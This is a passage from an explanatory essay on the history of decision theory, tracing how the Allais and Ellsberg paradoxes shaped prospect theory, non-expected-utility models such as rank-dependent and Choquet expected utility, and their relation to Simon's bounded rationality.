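Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time and accounted for repeated observations from the same person. They confirmed that people prefer every axiom to its reverse. But they found that people correct their choices more readily for the axiom than for its reverse only with transitivity and with the condition that a lottery chosen from three options must also be chosen when one of the other two is removed. They found no such difference for independence. Their new experiment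 with 451 people supported the original result for the three-option condition, with smaller effects.

The experiment also included a rule even closer to Allais's example. Under this rule, if two lotteries share a component, exchanging that component for another must not reverse the preference. Someone who chooses A and D violates it. Subjects adopted the rule and then broke it in only 22 cases. They changed their choices in 55 per cent of those cases, left them alone in 41 per cent and never simply dropped the rule. These results favour Savage, but subjects adopted the reverse rule and then broke it in only eight cases, too few for a firm comparison. By the method of Bayle and colleagues, the difference was not significant.

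### Error or considered preference?

A person who leaves a violation unchanged may be one of Ellsberg's deliberate violators, or may be tired or confused. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that subjects left 31 per cent of conflicts unchanged at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last. That difference could be due to chance, but in a version that charged subjects a dollar for choosing without the rule, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent, which suggests fatigue. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people have trouble seeing why their choices break an axiom about mixtures. The lottery questions also showed each mixture as a single gamble with the probabilities already multiplied out, so some apparent violations of independence may instead be violations of the reduction of compound lotteries.

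In the online experiment, less reflective people were more likely to revise their choices to fit independence. Those with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking did so in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 30 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn against reading much into a correlation, but it is some evidence against the idea that careful thought leads people to accept independence.

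All these methods put some pressure on the subject. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) classes both presenting axioms abstractly and confronting subjects directly with arguments as "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck reply that their subjects faced a rule they had picked themselves, so any advice was their own. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, went further in reducing the pressure. They asked people about hypothetical investments in several ways that expected utility treats as equivalent, showed them where their answers disagreed and let them reconsider, without ever stating an axiom. This removes the preaching, but a person who makes her answers agree has not said that she accepts the principle that makes the questions equivalent.

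People also sometimes approve of one principle and choose by another. Slovic and Tversky's later subjects preferred Allais's argument but chose as Savage would, while Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects adopted Savage's kind of rule and then broke it. Which side each group seems to support therefore depends on whether an experimenter looks at what they approve or what they choose. Reflection does not settle the dispute over independence in favour of either side, since some people correct themselves and others do not. Bayle and colleagues cite a recent replication in which violations again persisted despite Savage's arguments.

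Mongin proposes to look for people whose choices and principles agree. Subjects would make choices, mark the general rules they endorse on a list, and then choose again in new problems, so that nobody could appear consistent by repeating an old answer. The experimenter would count subjects as rational if their final choices followed the rules they had endorsed, and then see which rules those were. Vincent Eli tried a version of this in a 2017 doctoral thesis. More of the people who passed the test endorsed a rule favouring certainty than a rule based on expected utility. Mongin regards the result as provisional until someone repeats it with a wider choice of rules.

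## What did Kahneman and Tversky, and the theorists of the 1980s, make of the paradoxes?

In March 1979, *Econometrica*, the journal that had printed Allais's article, published "Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk" by Tversky and another Israeli psychologist, Daniel Kahneman. They gave subjects new versions of Allais's problems, without asking them to reconsider their answers, and proposed a theory of how people choose. Over the next ten years, economists and mathematicians developed several other theories, some permitting Allais's choices and some permitting Ellsberg's.

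### Allais's problems with ordinary sums

Kahneman and Tversky gave Israeli students and university teachers booklets of hypothetical choices. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. A month's income is easier to imagine than the fortunes in Allais's choices, which had left him open to the reply that nobody knows how they would feel about such sums.

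The table shows three pairs of problems. The percentages are the shares choosing each option.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | People asked | Safer | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais, first choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 72 | 82% | 18% |
| Allais, second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% | 83% |
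| Common ratio, first choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% | 20% |
| Common ratio, second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% | 65% |
| No certain prize, first choice | 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 86% | 14% |
| No certain prize, second choice | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 66 | 27% | 73% |

The second Allais choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 taken away from both options. If nothing has a utility of 0, the popular answer to the first choice means that

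$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400), \quad\text{so}\quad 0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500).$$

In the common ratio problems, the popular answer to the first choice requires $u(3000)/u(4000)$ to be above 0.8, and the popular answer to the second requires it to be below 0.8.

Kahneman and Tversky reported that 61 per cent of respondents gave the popular answer to both Allais questions. But if the same 72 people answered both, the results for each question imply that at least 65 per cent gave both popular answers, so the 61 per cent either refers to a somewhat different group or contains a slip. Either way, most respondents violated expected utility. Mongin cautions that the payoffs and probabilities were "artfully" calibrated, and thinks the lower rates in other experiments are more representative. In the first choice, the gamble is worth 2,409 pounds on average, nine more than the sure sum,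 so a person who takes the sure sum gives up little on average. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly the same, and the larger prize stands out.

The pattern also appeared when the prizes were not money. Of 72 people, 78 per cent preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50 per cent chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances were cut to 10 per cent for the short tour and 5 per cent for the long one, 67 per cent chose the long one.

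### The certainty effect

Kahneman and Tversky attributed most of these reversals to a certainty effect, the extra weight people give to outcomes that are certain rather than merely probable. Cutting the chance of winning a prize from 100 to 25 per cent reduces the prize's appeal more than cutting it from 80 to 20 per cent, though both cuts divide the chance by four.

This resembles Allais's "security", but Kahneman and Tversky had evidence that a taste for security could not fully explain it. They restated the common ratio problems with losses in place of gains. Given a choice between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 92 per cent of the 95 people took the risk. When the choice was between a 25 per cent chance of losing 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 4,000, 58 per cent chose the smaller loss. Someone who simply valued safety would have accepted the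 sure loss. Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses more repellent.

The last pair in the table shows that a preference can also reverse when no prize is certain, so the common ratio effect covers this pair but the certainty effect does not. Mongin points out that the certainty effect was never defined as exactly as the common consequence and common ratio effects, which makes it hard to vary systematically. Theorists have therefore classified the Allais paradox differently. Machina treats it as a common consequence effect without discussing certainty, and Munier prefers the certainty effect. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a very likely prize replaces the sure one. MacCrimmon and Larsson found violations without a sure prize, which favours the broader description, though a sure prize probably makes violations more common.

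### Values and decision weights

Prospect theory separates a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, a person simplifies the options, for instance by treating outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what she has now, and by cancelling parts that the options share. In the evaluation phase, she scores what is left. A prospect that offers $x$ with probability $p$, $y$ with probability $q$ and otherwise nothing scores

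$$V = \pi(p)\,v(x) + \pi(q)\,v(y).$$

Here $v$ is the value function and $\pi$ gives the decision weights. The formula is slightly different when all outcomes are gains or all are losses, because the person then treats the smallest gain or loss as certain.

The value function $v$ applies to changes in wealth, whereas Bernoulli's utility depended on total wealth. An extra pound adds less value to a large gain than to a small one, and an extra pound lost hurts less after a large loss than after a small one. Losses weigh more than equal gains. The shape of $v$ explains why people avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses, but it can't explain Allais's choices, because they involve only gains and the earlier algebra rules out every utility function, whatever its shape.

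The decision weights do that work. Since a certain prize has a weight of 1, the popular answer to the first Allais problem means that

$$v(2400) > \pi(0.66)\,v(2400) + \pi(0.33)\,v(2500),$$

which rearranges to

$$[1-\pi(0.66)]\,v(2400) > \pi(0.33)\,v(2500).$$

The popular answer to the second problem means that

$$\pi(0.33)\,v(2500) > \pi(0.34)\,v(2400).$$

Putting the two together and dividing by $v(2400)$ gives

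$$1-\pi(0.66) > \pi(0.34), \quad\text{so}\quad \pi(0.66)+\pi(0.34) < 1.$$

Although the chances 0.66 and 0.34 add up to one, their weights must add up to less than one, a property Kahneman and Tversky called subcertainty. A similar calculation for the common ratio problems shows that $\pi(0.2)/\pi(0.25)$ must exceed $\pi(0.8)$, although both would equal 0.8 if each weight were the same as its probability.

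Someone who gives a 34 per cent chance less than proportional weight still knows that the chance is 34 per cent, so the weights are not beliefs. Kahneman and Tversky mentioned ambiguity only in passing, as something that might also affect the weights. The idea of weighting probabilities was not new. Preston and Baratta had reported in 1948 that bidders overvalue small chances, and Mongin thinks that Edwards, who took up the subject in the 1950s, inspired prospect theory more than its inventors acknowledged.

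### The norm left standing

Kahneman and Tversky began their article by observing that economists accepted expected utility as a normative model and also used it widely to describe behavior. Economists assumed, they wrote, that all reasonable people would wish to obey the axioms and that most people usually do. Kahneman and Tversky challenged the second assumption but not the first, which Allais had disputed.

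Kahneman and Tversky wrote that departures from expected utility must lead to unacceptable results, such as inconsistencies and choices of dominated options. They added that people would normally correct these on noticing them, but often have no opportunity to notice. Savage had described his own change of mind in much the same way.

Tversky had reason to doubt this. In an experiment he and Slovic had published five years earlier, few people revised their choices after reading an argument against them. In a 1975 article, "A Critique of Expected Utility Theory", he was still asking whether such choices might be reasonable. Someone who turns down a sure fortune and wins nothing will feel regret, and if the regret is part of the outcome, Allais's choices need not violate the theory. Tversky thought that an adequate theory of rational choice had to consider whether regret was a legitimate thing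 to count, as well as whether people's preferences were consistent. By 1979 he had stopped raising such questions. In 1986 he and Kahneman argued that no single theory could both describe people's choices and serve as a standard for them.

Mongin dates the modern view of the Allais paradox, as an empirical refutation and nothing else, to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. Other experimenters had already found high rates of violation, so he thinks the article stood out for what they chose to ignore. He reads Tversky's 1975 article as a dramatic change of mind. That may be a little strong, since Tversky and Slovic had ended their 1974 study unable to reconcile its two halves, and a psychologist could reasonably decide that describing behaviour was more tractable.

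Heukelom (2005), in *The Origin of Prospect Theory, or Testing the Intuitive Statistician*, traces Kahneman and Tversky's approach to their earlier research. Tversky belonged to mathematical psychology, which compared what people do with what decision theory says they should do, without calling the difference an error. Kahneman had spent most of the 1960s studying perception and ran a vision laboratory at the Hebrew University. In that field, an error was a real mistake, such as seeing two equal lines as unequal. When the two began working together around 1971, they combined these approaches by taking the right answer from expected utility and the probability calculus, and treating departures from it as something like optical illusions.

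On this account, Kahneman and Tversky kept expected utility as the norm because they could only call a choice an illusion by comparing it with a correct answer. Kahneman recalled that about nine tenths of the article already existed when they presented it at a conference in the spring of 1975, and that they spent three years revising it for a demanding journal. Keeping the norm must have made the article easier for economists to accept, though Heukelom attributes the split between norm and description to the pair's training, not to tactics.

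Heukelom also argues that economists did not distinguish between normative and descriptive theories, which allowed Kahneman and Tversky to impose the distinction on them. This fits much of the applied economics of the 1970s, which used expected utility to describe how investors and insurance buyers behaved. It does not fit the theory's founders. In Paris in 1952, Marschak and Samuelson had already given up the claim that expected utility described actual behavior, and had drawn the line between the normative and the descriptive in almost the same place as Kahneman and Tversky did a quarter of a century later.

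Once theorists had separated the question of how people should choose from that of how they do choose, each could have its own specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) defines its subject as the study of regularities in the choices people are disposed to make, and describes much of the work as building and testing formal models that fit behaviour better than expected utility does. An Allais problem is a test of such models.

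### What the new theories had to keep

In a survey of the new theories, Fishburn writes that the economists and mathematicians who built them wanted to allow for predictable violations of expected utility without losing too much of its elegance and analytical power. In particular, they wanted the theories to respect dominance.

Prospect theory could favour a dominated option. Suppose it overweights small chances, giving a 1 per cent chance a decision weight of 0.055 and a 2 per cent chance a weight of 0.081. Ticket S offers a 1 per cent chance of 100 dollars and a separate 1 per cent chance of 101 dollars. Ticket T offers a 2 per cent chance of 101 dollars, so it dominates S. But S scores $0.055\,v(100) + 0.055\,v(101)$, or roughly 0.11 times the value of 100 dollars, while T scores only about 0.081 times that value, because two separate 1 per cent chances get more total weight than one 2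 per cent chance.

To avoid this problem, Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people notice dominated options while editing and discard them. That assumption keeps anyone from choosing S over T directly, but it leaves preferences circular. For some sure sum whose value lies between the two scores, a person prefers S to the sure sum, the sure sum to T, and T to S. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that real people might behave this way. Most economists wanted a theory without circular preferences, and they found several. By the time of Starmer's survey, *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (2000), the number of alternatives to expected utility was "well into double figures".

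### Machina's fanning curves

In 1982 the American economist Mark Machina published his own alternative to expected utility. He dropped the independence axiom, kept the others, and assumed that preferences vary smoothly as the probabilities change.

A diagram shows what this means. Allais's four lotteries involve the same three prizes, so two numbers identify each lottery.

| Lottery | Chance of nothing (across) | Chance of 500 million (up) |
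|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 0 |
| D | 90% | 10% |

The step from A to B goes one percentage point across and ten points up, and so does the step from C to D. An indifference curve joins lotteries that a person likes equally. Its slope is how many points the chance of 500 million must rise to make up for a one-point rise in the chance of nothing. If the slope is above ten, she prefers A to B.

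Under expected utility, indifference curves are straight lines with the same slope, $u(100)/[u(500)-u(100)]$ if winning nothing has a utility of 0. Someone who demands more than ten points at A must therefore demand more than ten at C. Machina proposed that the curves fan out, growing steeper as the lotteries get better. A person is then more averse to risk when holding a good lottery than when holding a poor one, so the slope can be above ten near A and below ten near C.

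One formula of the type he allows scores a lottery by its average utility plus half the square of a second average, which uses different utilities. In the first average, winning nothing has a utility of 0, 100 million francs has 1 and 500 million has 1.15. In the second, winning nothing has 0 and either prize has 1, so the average is the chance of winning something.

| Lottery | First average | Chance of winning something | Score |
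|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
| B | 1.005 | 0.99 | 1.005 + 0.490 = 1.495 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 + 0.006 = 0.116 |
| D | 0.115 | 0.10 | 0.115 + 0.005 = 0.120 |

The person chooses A over B and D over C. In the diagram, her curves have a slope of about 13 at A and about 7 at C.

Machina showed that, for small changes around any one lottery, a person following a smooth rule of this type acts as though she were maximising expected utility, with a utility function specific to that lottery. In the example, 500 million is worth 1.075 times as much as 100 million to her when she holds A, and 1.135 times as much when she holds C. The ratio has to be below 1.1 for the first of Allais's choices and above it for the second. Expected utility cannot produce both choices because it allows her only one utility function. Many of its results still hold, because economists can establish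 them for all these local utility functions at once. For example, if extra money has decreasing value under all her local utility functions, she avoids any change that spreads out the prizes but leaves their average the same.

Machina's hypothesis that the curves fan out covers both the common consequence and common ratio effects, and experimenters can test it because it rules out the opposite reversals. But it describes the pattern in the choices without explaining why the curves should fan out or what the chooser attends to.

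### Weighting ranks instead of chances

In the same year the Australian economist John Quiggin found a way to keep decision weights without violating dominance. His theory, which economists now call rank-dependent utility, applies the weighting function $w$ to cumulative chances, such as the chance of winning at least a given sum. He did not apply it to the chance of each separate prize. The weight of a prize is the difference between two such numbers:

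$$\text{weight of } x = w(\text{chance of } x \text{ or more}) - w(\text{chance of more than } x).$$

The function $w$ rises from 0 to 1. If $w(p)=p$, the rule is expected utility.

Dominance holds because splitting a chance no longer changes its total weight. With the same numbers as before, ticket S gives 101 dollars a weight of 0.055 and 100 dollars a weight of $0.081-0.055=0.026$. The total is 0.081, the same as for T, so T now wins because its prize is larger.

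Allais's lotteries work out as follows when $u(0)=0$ and the prizes are in millions:

| Lottery | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|
| A | $u(100)$ |
| B | $w(0.10)\,u(500) + [w(0.99)-w(0.10)]\,u(100)$ |
| C | $w(0.11)\,u(100)$ |
| D | $w(0.10)\,u(500)$ |

A beats B if

$$[1-w(0.99)+w(0.10)]\,u(100) > w(0.10)\,u(500),$$

and D beats C if

$$w(0.10)\,u(500) > w(0.11)\,u(100).$$

Both can hold for some value of $u(500)$ only if the left side of the first line exceeds the right side of the second, and this simplifies to

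$$1-w(0.99) > w(0.11)-w(0.10).$$

The percentage point that turns a 99 per cent chance into a certainty must count for more than the point that turns 10 per cent into 11. Expected utility counts both points the same, so no value of $u(500)$ can explain both choices in the Allais paradox.

The rank-dependent formula comes closer to Allais's reasons than Machina's curves do. Allais had argued that the chances in a lottery may complement one another, and in this formula the same 11 chances carry a different weight depending on what the rest of the lottery pays. He arrived at a formula of this type in the 1980s.

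Independence still holds when changing the shared part does not change the ranking of the prizes. In Allais's problem, the shared 89 per cent chance yields the middle prize in the first pair and the worst outcome in the second, so the change moves the shared part from one rank to another.

### Independence or reduction?

Machina and Quiggin both attributed the choices in Allais's problems to violations of the independence axiom. Both also assumed that people reduce compound lotteries to simple ones, although Kahneman and Tversky had published evidence against this.

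Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game to 141 people. In the first stage there is a 75 per cent chance that the game ends with nothing. Otherwise the player goes on to the second stage and receives either 3,000 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, having chosen between these before the game began. Over the whole game, the options are a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, the same as in the second common ratio problem. In that problem 65 per cent had picked the chance of 4,000. In the two-stage game 78 per cent picked the 3,000, nearly the same share as when people were offered the second-stage choice on its own.

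Kahneman and Tversky called this the isolation effect. People seem to ignore the stage that both options share, so the shared 75 per cent chance of nothing makes no difference to their choice, just as the independence axiom requires. But most of them do not treat the two-stage game and the one-stage gamble as equivalent.

This result means that the paradoxes do not necessarily refute independence, since the assumption that fails may be reduction. Most theorists kept reduction, and Mongin suspects they did so mainly because it makes alternatives to expected utility easier to develop mathematically. The Israeli economist Uzi Segal instead built a theory in 1990 that gives up reduction. The isolation effect also helps explain why Savage's table of tickets works on people, since the table shows the shared outcome in its own column, where it is easy to cancel.

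### Beliefs that do not add up

Rank-dependent utility can't explain the choices Ellsberg described. If someone gives the three colours in his urn definite probabilities and applies any weighting function $w$ to them, the usual choices still require red to be both more and less probable than black, because $w$ rises with the probability. Machina's smooth preferences lead to the same contradiction. Any rule that starts from one set of probabilities and respects dominance must treat the more probable winning colour as the better bet. A theory that permits Ellsberg's choices therefore has to represent beliefs differently.

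In 1989 David Schmeidler, an Israeli mathematician and economist, replaced the probability of an event with a weight that economists call a capacity. An impossible event has a capacity of 0, a certain event has a capacity of 1, and adding states to an event never lowers its capacity. But when two events can't both happen, their capacities need not add up to the capacity of one or the other happening.

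For the three-colour urn, let red have a capacity of 1/3 and black or yellow a capacity of 2/3, since the chooser knows these odds. Let black and yellow have capacities of only 1/6 each, and red or yellow a capacity of 1/2. As in Ellsberg's example, 100 dollars has a utility of 6 and nothing has a utility of 0. The bet on red is then worth 2 and the bet on black 1, while the bet on black or yellow is worth 4 and the bet on red or yellow 3. The person therefore makes the usual choices, preferring red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow.

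Fellner had needed something like this in 1961, because he predicted the second choice wrongly if he slanted each colour's weight separately and added the weights up. A capacity gives every combination of colours its own weight, so black and yellow together can keep their full weight of 2/3 even if their separate weights add up to only 1/3. The difference reflects how little the chooser knows about either colour alone.

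Acts with more than two possible payoffs require a way of averaging with weights that do not add up. Schmeidler used a method that the French mathematician Gustave Choquet had devised in the 1950s, and his theory is known as Choquet expected utility. It builds up the payoff in layers. Suppose an act has a utility of 6 on yellow, 3 on red and 0 on black. It gives at least 3 on red or yellow, which has a capacity of 1/2, and 3 more on yellow, which has a capacity of 1/6, so it is worth

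$$3\times\tfrac12 + 3\times\tfrac16 = 2.$$

Quiggin's rule applies the same method to known odds, with $w(P(E))$ as the capacity of each event $E$. The two men had reached similar mathematics while working on different problems.

Schmeidler supplied axioms as well as a formula. He worked with acts whose prizes are lottery tickets with known odds, and required independence only among acts that rank the states in the same way. A bet on black and a bet on yellow rank them differently, because each pays where the other fails. Suppose each bet is worth 1 and, as in Raiffa's example, a fair coin decides which one you hold. You then have an even chance of winning if the ball is black or yellow. That is an expected utility of 3 on an event with capacity 2/3, so the combination is worth 2. Under full independence, it would be worth only 1.

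Raiffa had used the coin to argue that a dislike of ambiguous bets was a mistake. Schmeidler used it to define uncertainty aversion, his name for what others soon called ambiguity aversion. A person is averse to uncertainty if, whenever she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a chance mixture of them at least as much as either one. Capacities can also represent the opposite attitude. If black and yellow each had a capacity of 1/2, and red or yellow had 5/6, the person would prefer the ambiguous bet in both pairs, like the minority who Ellsberg had insisted were no less reasonable.

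### The worst case over a set of probabilities

In another 1989 article, Schmeidler and his former student Gilboa represented poor information differently. Their chooser considers a set of probability distributions instead of one. She works out each act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility.

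The most obvious set for the three-colour urn contains every distribution that fits what the chooser knows, with anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. She may instead hold a narrower set, for instance because she thinks extremely lopsided urns can be ignored. The table gives the value of each bet under Schmeidler's capacities and under the worst-case rule with each set.

| Bet | Capacities above | Worst case, 0 to 60 black balls | Worst case, 15 to 45 black balls |
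|---|---|---|---|
| on red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| on black | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on red or yellow | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| on black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

As under Ellsberg's rule, the worst case differs from bet to bet, which is how the chooser can make both usual choices without contradiction.

With the widest set, the rule is too cautious to be sensible. It gives the bet on red the same value as the bet on red or yellow, although the second wins whenever the first does and also wins on yellow. The extra chance adds nothing because there might be no yellow balls. With the narrower set, the rule avoids this problem and agrees with Schmeidler's capacities for all four bets. The two theories often agree for cautious choosers, but each covers cases the other does not. The worst-case rule, for example, cannot account for Ellsberg's minority.

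Ellsberg's 1961 rule gives the same four numbers as the last column when the chooser has a confidence of one half in her best estimate. His rule averages the estimate with the worst case. This is equivalent to taking the worst case over a smaller set of distributions, each pulled part of the way towards the estimate. With confidence of one half, the limits of 0 and 60 black balls move halfway towards 30, to 15 and 45. Ellsberg's rule had lacked axioms on preferences, which Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied. The important ones are Schmeidler's aversion to uncertainty and a weak form of independence that applies only when the chooser mixes each of two acts with the same constant outcome, which can't serve as a hedge.

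Savage told Fellner in 1963 that he hoped he would not be blind to a better system if one came along. He died in 1971, before the theories of the 1980s appeared. Whether they are better depends on what one asks of a standard of rational choice, but it was now possible to give up the sure-thing principle and still have an axiomatic theory. Dekel and Lipman (2010), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, credit Allais and Ellsberg, followed by Machina, Schmeidler, and Gilboa and Schmeidler, with a complete reconsideration of expected utility and subjective probability.

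The two theories of 1989 cannot explain Allais's choices. Both assume people obey independence whenever the odds are known, so, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, they rule out choosing both A and D.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman combined the two lines of work in their 1992 article "Advances in Prospect Theory". They kept the value function, with its reference point and heavier weight on losses, and replaced the old decision weights with rank-dependent ones, calculated separately for gains and losses. This removed the circular preferences involving tickets S and T, so they no longer needed to assume that people discard dominated options while editing.

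They also allowed the weights to depend on events, as Schmeidler had. For Allais's lotteries, the weight of an event is a function of its known probability, and the curvature of that function, $w$, produces the certainty effect. For Ellsberg's urn, the weight is assigned directly to the event and may be lower when the odds are vague. One formula thus accommodates both paradoxes, but through separate features, so a person's weights may show either departure without the other.

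To find the shape of $w$ and $v$, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford about gambles for sums up to a few hundred dollars. For the typical student, the value of a gain $x$ was about $x^{0.88}$, and $w$ overweighted small chances and underweighted large ones. Their fitted function gives these weights:

| Chance | 10% | 11% | 33% | 34% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
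| Weight | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.334 | 0.339 | 0.912 |

Going from 99 per cent to certainty therefore adds 0.088 to the decision weight, while going from 10 to 11 per cent adds only 0.009, so the condition for Allais's choices holds easily.

Whether the theory predicts those choices also depends on the prizes. In the 1979 problems, 2,500 is worth 1.037 times as much as 2,400 on the fitted value function. The gamble in the first problem scores 0.924, against 1 for the sure 2,400. In the second problem, a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 scores 0.346, against 0.339 for a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. These predictions match what most people chose. With Allais's original sums, however, 500 million is worth about four times as much as 100 million on the same function. Lottery B scores 1.49, against 1 for A, so the theory predicts B and D, the riskier pair, which expected utility also allows.

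Explaining Allais's own choices in this way requires assuming that value flattens out much more for enormous sums than for a few hundred dollars. That is plausible, and Allais had assumed something similar when he imagined that the first 100 million would nearly satisfy a person's wishes. With these weights, 500 million must be worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as 100 million to explain the choices, while under expected utility no ratio can explain them.

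## What did the paradoxes contribute to bounded rationality and behavioural economics?

Behavioural economics uses psychological findings to explain economic choices, and the Conversable Economist blog rightly describes the Allais paradox as one of its building blocks. Neither paradox, however, led Herbert Simon to the idea that human rationality is bounded. He had his main idea before Allais and Ellsberg published their examples, and he did not rely on either paradox when he developed it. A common account of the field's origins gets this wrong. It says that Allais and Ellsberg showed people to be less rational than economists had assumed, that Simon then concluded that rationality is bounded, and that Kahneman, Tversky and Richard Thaler developed the field from there.

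### Playgrounds, houses and chess

In 1934–35 Simon, then a student of public administration, studied how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department shared the job. Their heads agreed about its aims but quarrelled constantly over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to economics textbooks, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that they couldn't do this because nobody could measure what a dollar of either produced. One official saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children played under adult guidance.

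Simon generalised from such cases in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). The textbook chooser knows every option, can work out the consequences of each and compares them on a single scale of utility. Real managers pursue nearer goals whose achievement they can observe, divide the work among specialists and accept results that are good enough. Simon called choice under these limits bounded rationality.

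Simon began to put the idea into mathematics in the summer of 1952, a few months after the Paris conference. In a RAND draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he credited discussions that summer with four colleagues, including Norman Dalkey, who had spotted the independence assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern had left unstated (Simon 1953). Simon was therefore close to people who were arguing about the axioms, but he was working on a different problem. In the version published in 1955, he wanted to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power that living creatures have.

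Simon's main example is a person selling a house who receives offers day by day and must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. Simon showed how to find the best price to hold out for, which is the average amount the seller would get by waiting and choosing well later. The calculation starts from the last day and works backwards. Suppose each day's offer is equally likely to be $10,000, $14,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. That last offer is worth $14,000 on average, so on the day before he should refuse $10,000. With two days still to come, waiting is worth about $15,333, so he should refuse $14,000 as well.

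This calculation requires the odds of every offer on every future day, which few sellers know. Simon's seller instead starts with a fairly high price, adjusts it as offers come in, and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. The acceptable price is an aspiration level, which rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Chess players face a similar difficulty, although no information is hidden from them. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game could be played in about $10^{24}$ different ways. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position and then checked the opponent's replies, which required examining fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions he tried. In a companion paper of 1956, he argued that creatures with simple rules can do well enough when their environment has a helpful structure.

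### What Simon made of the paradoxes

Simon did not mention Allais or his lotteries in the 1955 article. He wrote that recent work had raised great doubts about economic man, but declined to discuss whether those doubts were justified. He himself claimed that there was no evidence that people perform the textbook computations in choices "of any complexity". Allais's problems would have supported this claim poorly, because each offers two options and states every probability.

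A footnote in the article comes much closer to Ellsberg's work, six years before he published his urn problems. Simon had given students and friends a problem by the economist Franco Modigliani about a hot-dog stand, in which the outcome depended heavily on an uncertain event. They disliked an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin when they could not compute the odds. But they were also extremely reluctant to choose from the options the problem allowed, and tried to invent safer ones. Ellsberg's respondents accepted the bets as given, and he asked which probabilities could fit their choices. Simon instead concluded that people who find no satisfactory option look for others.

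When Simon surveyed theories of decision-making for economists in 1959, he did not use the Allais paradox, although his bibliography includes Savage's book, which discusses it at length. The bibliography also includes Edwards's 1954 review and the gambling experiments of Mosteller and Nogee, but nothing by Allais. Simon instead took examples from an experiment in which people repeatedly guess which of two signals will come next. If one signal appears at random 70 per cent of the time, someone who always guesses it will be right 70 per cent of the time. But many people guess it only about 70 per cent of the time, and so are right only 58 per cent of the time ($0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3$).

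Simon's 1978 lecture is the best place to look for a change of mind, because he argued there that experiments had refuted expected utility. He cited Kahneman and Tversky's research on how people use evidence, and Howard Kunreuther's studies of whether people buy flood insurance. He stressed that people did not even behave *as if* they had done the calculations, which answered Milton Friedman's defence that a theory's assumptions may be unrealistic if its predictions are good enough. Again he named neither Allais nor Ellsberg. He also said that people had perhaps followed the theory in the earliest and simplest experiments, and that wide departures appeared once experimenters added small complications. Allais's problems don't fit that account, because they were early and very simple.

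### Cannot optimise, or need not obey?

Simon's argument concerns what people are able to do. He would have no objection to a seller using the best price if the seller had a computer and a reliable forecast of every offer. But a computer would not help the person who chooses A over B and D over C in Allais's problem, because she already knows the odds, can do the arithmetic and may still want a guaranteed fortune. Ellsberg's chooser lacks information that a better calculator can't supply, and she may understand exactly how her bets conflict with the sure-thing principle.

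Satisficing does not explain Allais's pattern either. In the basic form of Simon's rule, a person looks for an option whose every possible outcome is satisfactory. If 100 million francs is satisfactory and nothing is not, she takes A, but neither C nor D passes. The rule then tells her to lower her sights or look for other options, and gives no reason to prefer D. Suppose instead that she picks the option with the better chance of a satisfactory outcome. The result depends on what she counts as satisfactory:

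| Satisfactory outcome | A | B | C | D | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million or more | 100% | 99% | 11% | 10% | A and C |
| 500 million | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% | B and D |

Both pairs obey expected utility, because this rule gives satisfactory outcomes a utility of 1 and all others 0. She would choose A and D only if her standard were 100 million in the first problem and 500 million in the second. Simon expected standards to fall when prospects worsen, but here her standard would rise.

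Simon, Allais and Ellsberg all denied that departing from the standard theory makes a person irrational. The Chicago economist Gary Becker used "irrational" for any deviation from utility maximisation, and Simon remarked that his own bounded rationality would therefore count as irrationality in Becker's vocabulary. But Simon wanted a theory of how to decide, including when to stop searching for options. Allais and Ellsberg took the options as given and asked which preferences among them a reasonable person may have.

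### From bags of chips to engineers and lawyers

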